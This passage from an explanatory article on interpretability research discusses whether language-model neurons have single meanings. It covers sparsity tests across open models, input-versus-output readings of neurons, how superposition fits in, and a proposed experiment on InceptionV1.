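On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) claim that the neurons of language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They include random directions as a baseline, a comparison that is needed when the standard for "one meaning" is loose. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper makes a more technical case for his claims but is not an independent check of them.

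In one experiment they used a model that sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each token, they kept only the most strongly active neurons, set the rest to zero and measured how much the model's loss, its error in predicting text, increased. Keeping the top 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%.

The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then extended this test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports that larger models can manage with a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more neurons. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier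 to read because their neurons are narrower. Each neuron may be easier to read, but explaining a single prediction will require reading many more of them. The test doesn't measure whether each neuron has one main job.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, came closer to addressing that question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had introduced in July. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

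Whether a neuron seems to have a single meaning can depend on whether we measure its inputs or its outputs. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when it fires didn't mention the name. But its output has a single effect: it makes the model more likely to say "John". Measuring outputs somewhat favours single meanings, because a neuron can only add one vector or its opposite. That vector could still mix two unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that this was rare.

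They also tested neurons on practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is similar to what Google DeepMind had found for SAEs.

### What remains of superposition

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the hypothesis has lost its two original examples, but it still has evidence from other real networks. In 2023 researchers used probes to search language models and reported clear cases of superposition, as well as neurons with a single meaning. Cammarata's reading of an image network doesn't change those results, although someone could look for unifying concepts in the language models too.

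Even if each of GPT-2 XL's neurons had only one meaning, the model could still store features in superposition in the state those neurons share. All 307,200 neurons add their output vectors to a running state of only 1,600 numbers, and at most 1,600 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. Unless most neurons write the same few things, their outputs must overlap. SAEs that researchers train on this shared state may therefore still have superposed features to separate.

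### Whether the field corrected itself

The episode can be seen as a late correction. The images were public and anyone could examine the neuron, yet the new reading came from one of the people who had made the original mistake. HeadTopics reports his remark that the new reading took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. On this view the field can correct itself, but public access did little to speed it up. Few SAE results depend on 4e:55 as a premise, so the correction leaves most of them intact. The early examples mattered more as a reason to stop studying neurons, and researchers who now want to study them again have lost several years.

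The main change may instead be in what counts as one meaning. Researchers in 2020 sorted images by the nouns people use for them, and by that standard a neuron for cats and cars has two meanings. Cammarata asks how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, while Shone and Dunlap ask what it adds to the output. All three could be right about the same neuron. In that case, the 2020 researchers described the neuron correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, and the 1.7% and the 90% should both be accepted as answers to different questions.

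Nanda's objections suggest that the dispute is unfinished, so researchers need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Cammarata's account of superposition suggests one. If a network packs concepts into neurons arbitrarily, many arrangements would work almost equally well, so cats might share a neuron with cars in one training run and with teapots in another. Recursive generalization implies that concepts sharing a neuron should usually be related. Researchers could train many copies of InceptionV1 from different random starts, list the pairs of concepts that share a neuron, and mix them with random pairs. People who didn't know which pairs were which could then judge how similar the two concepts in each pair are.
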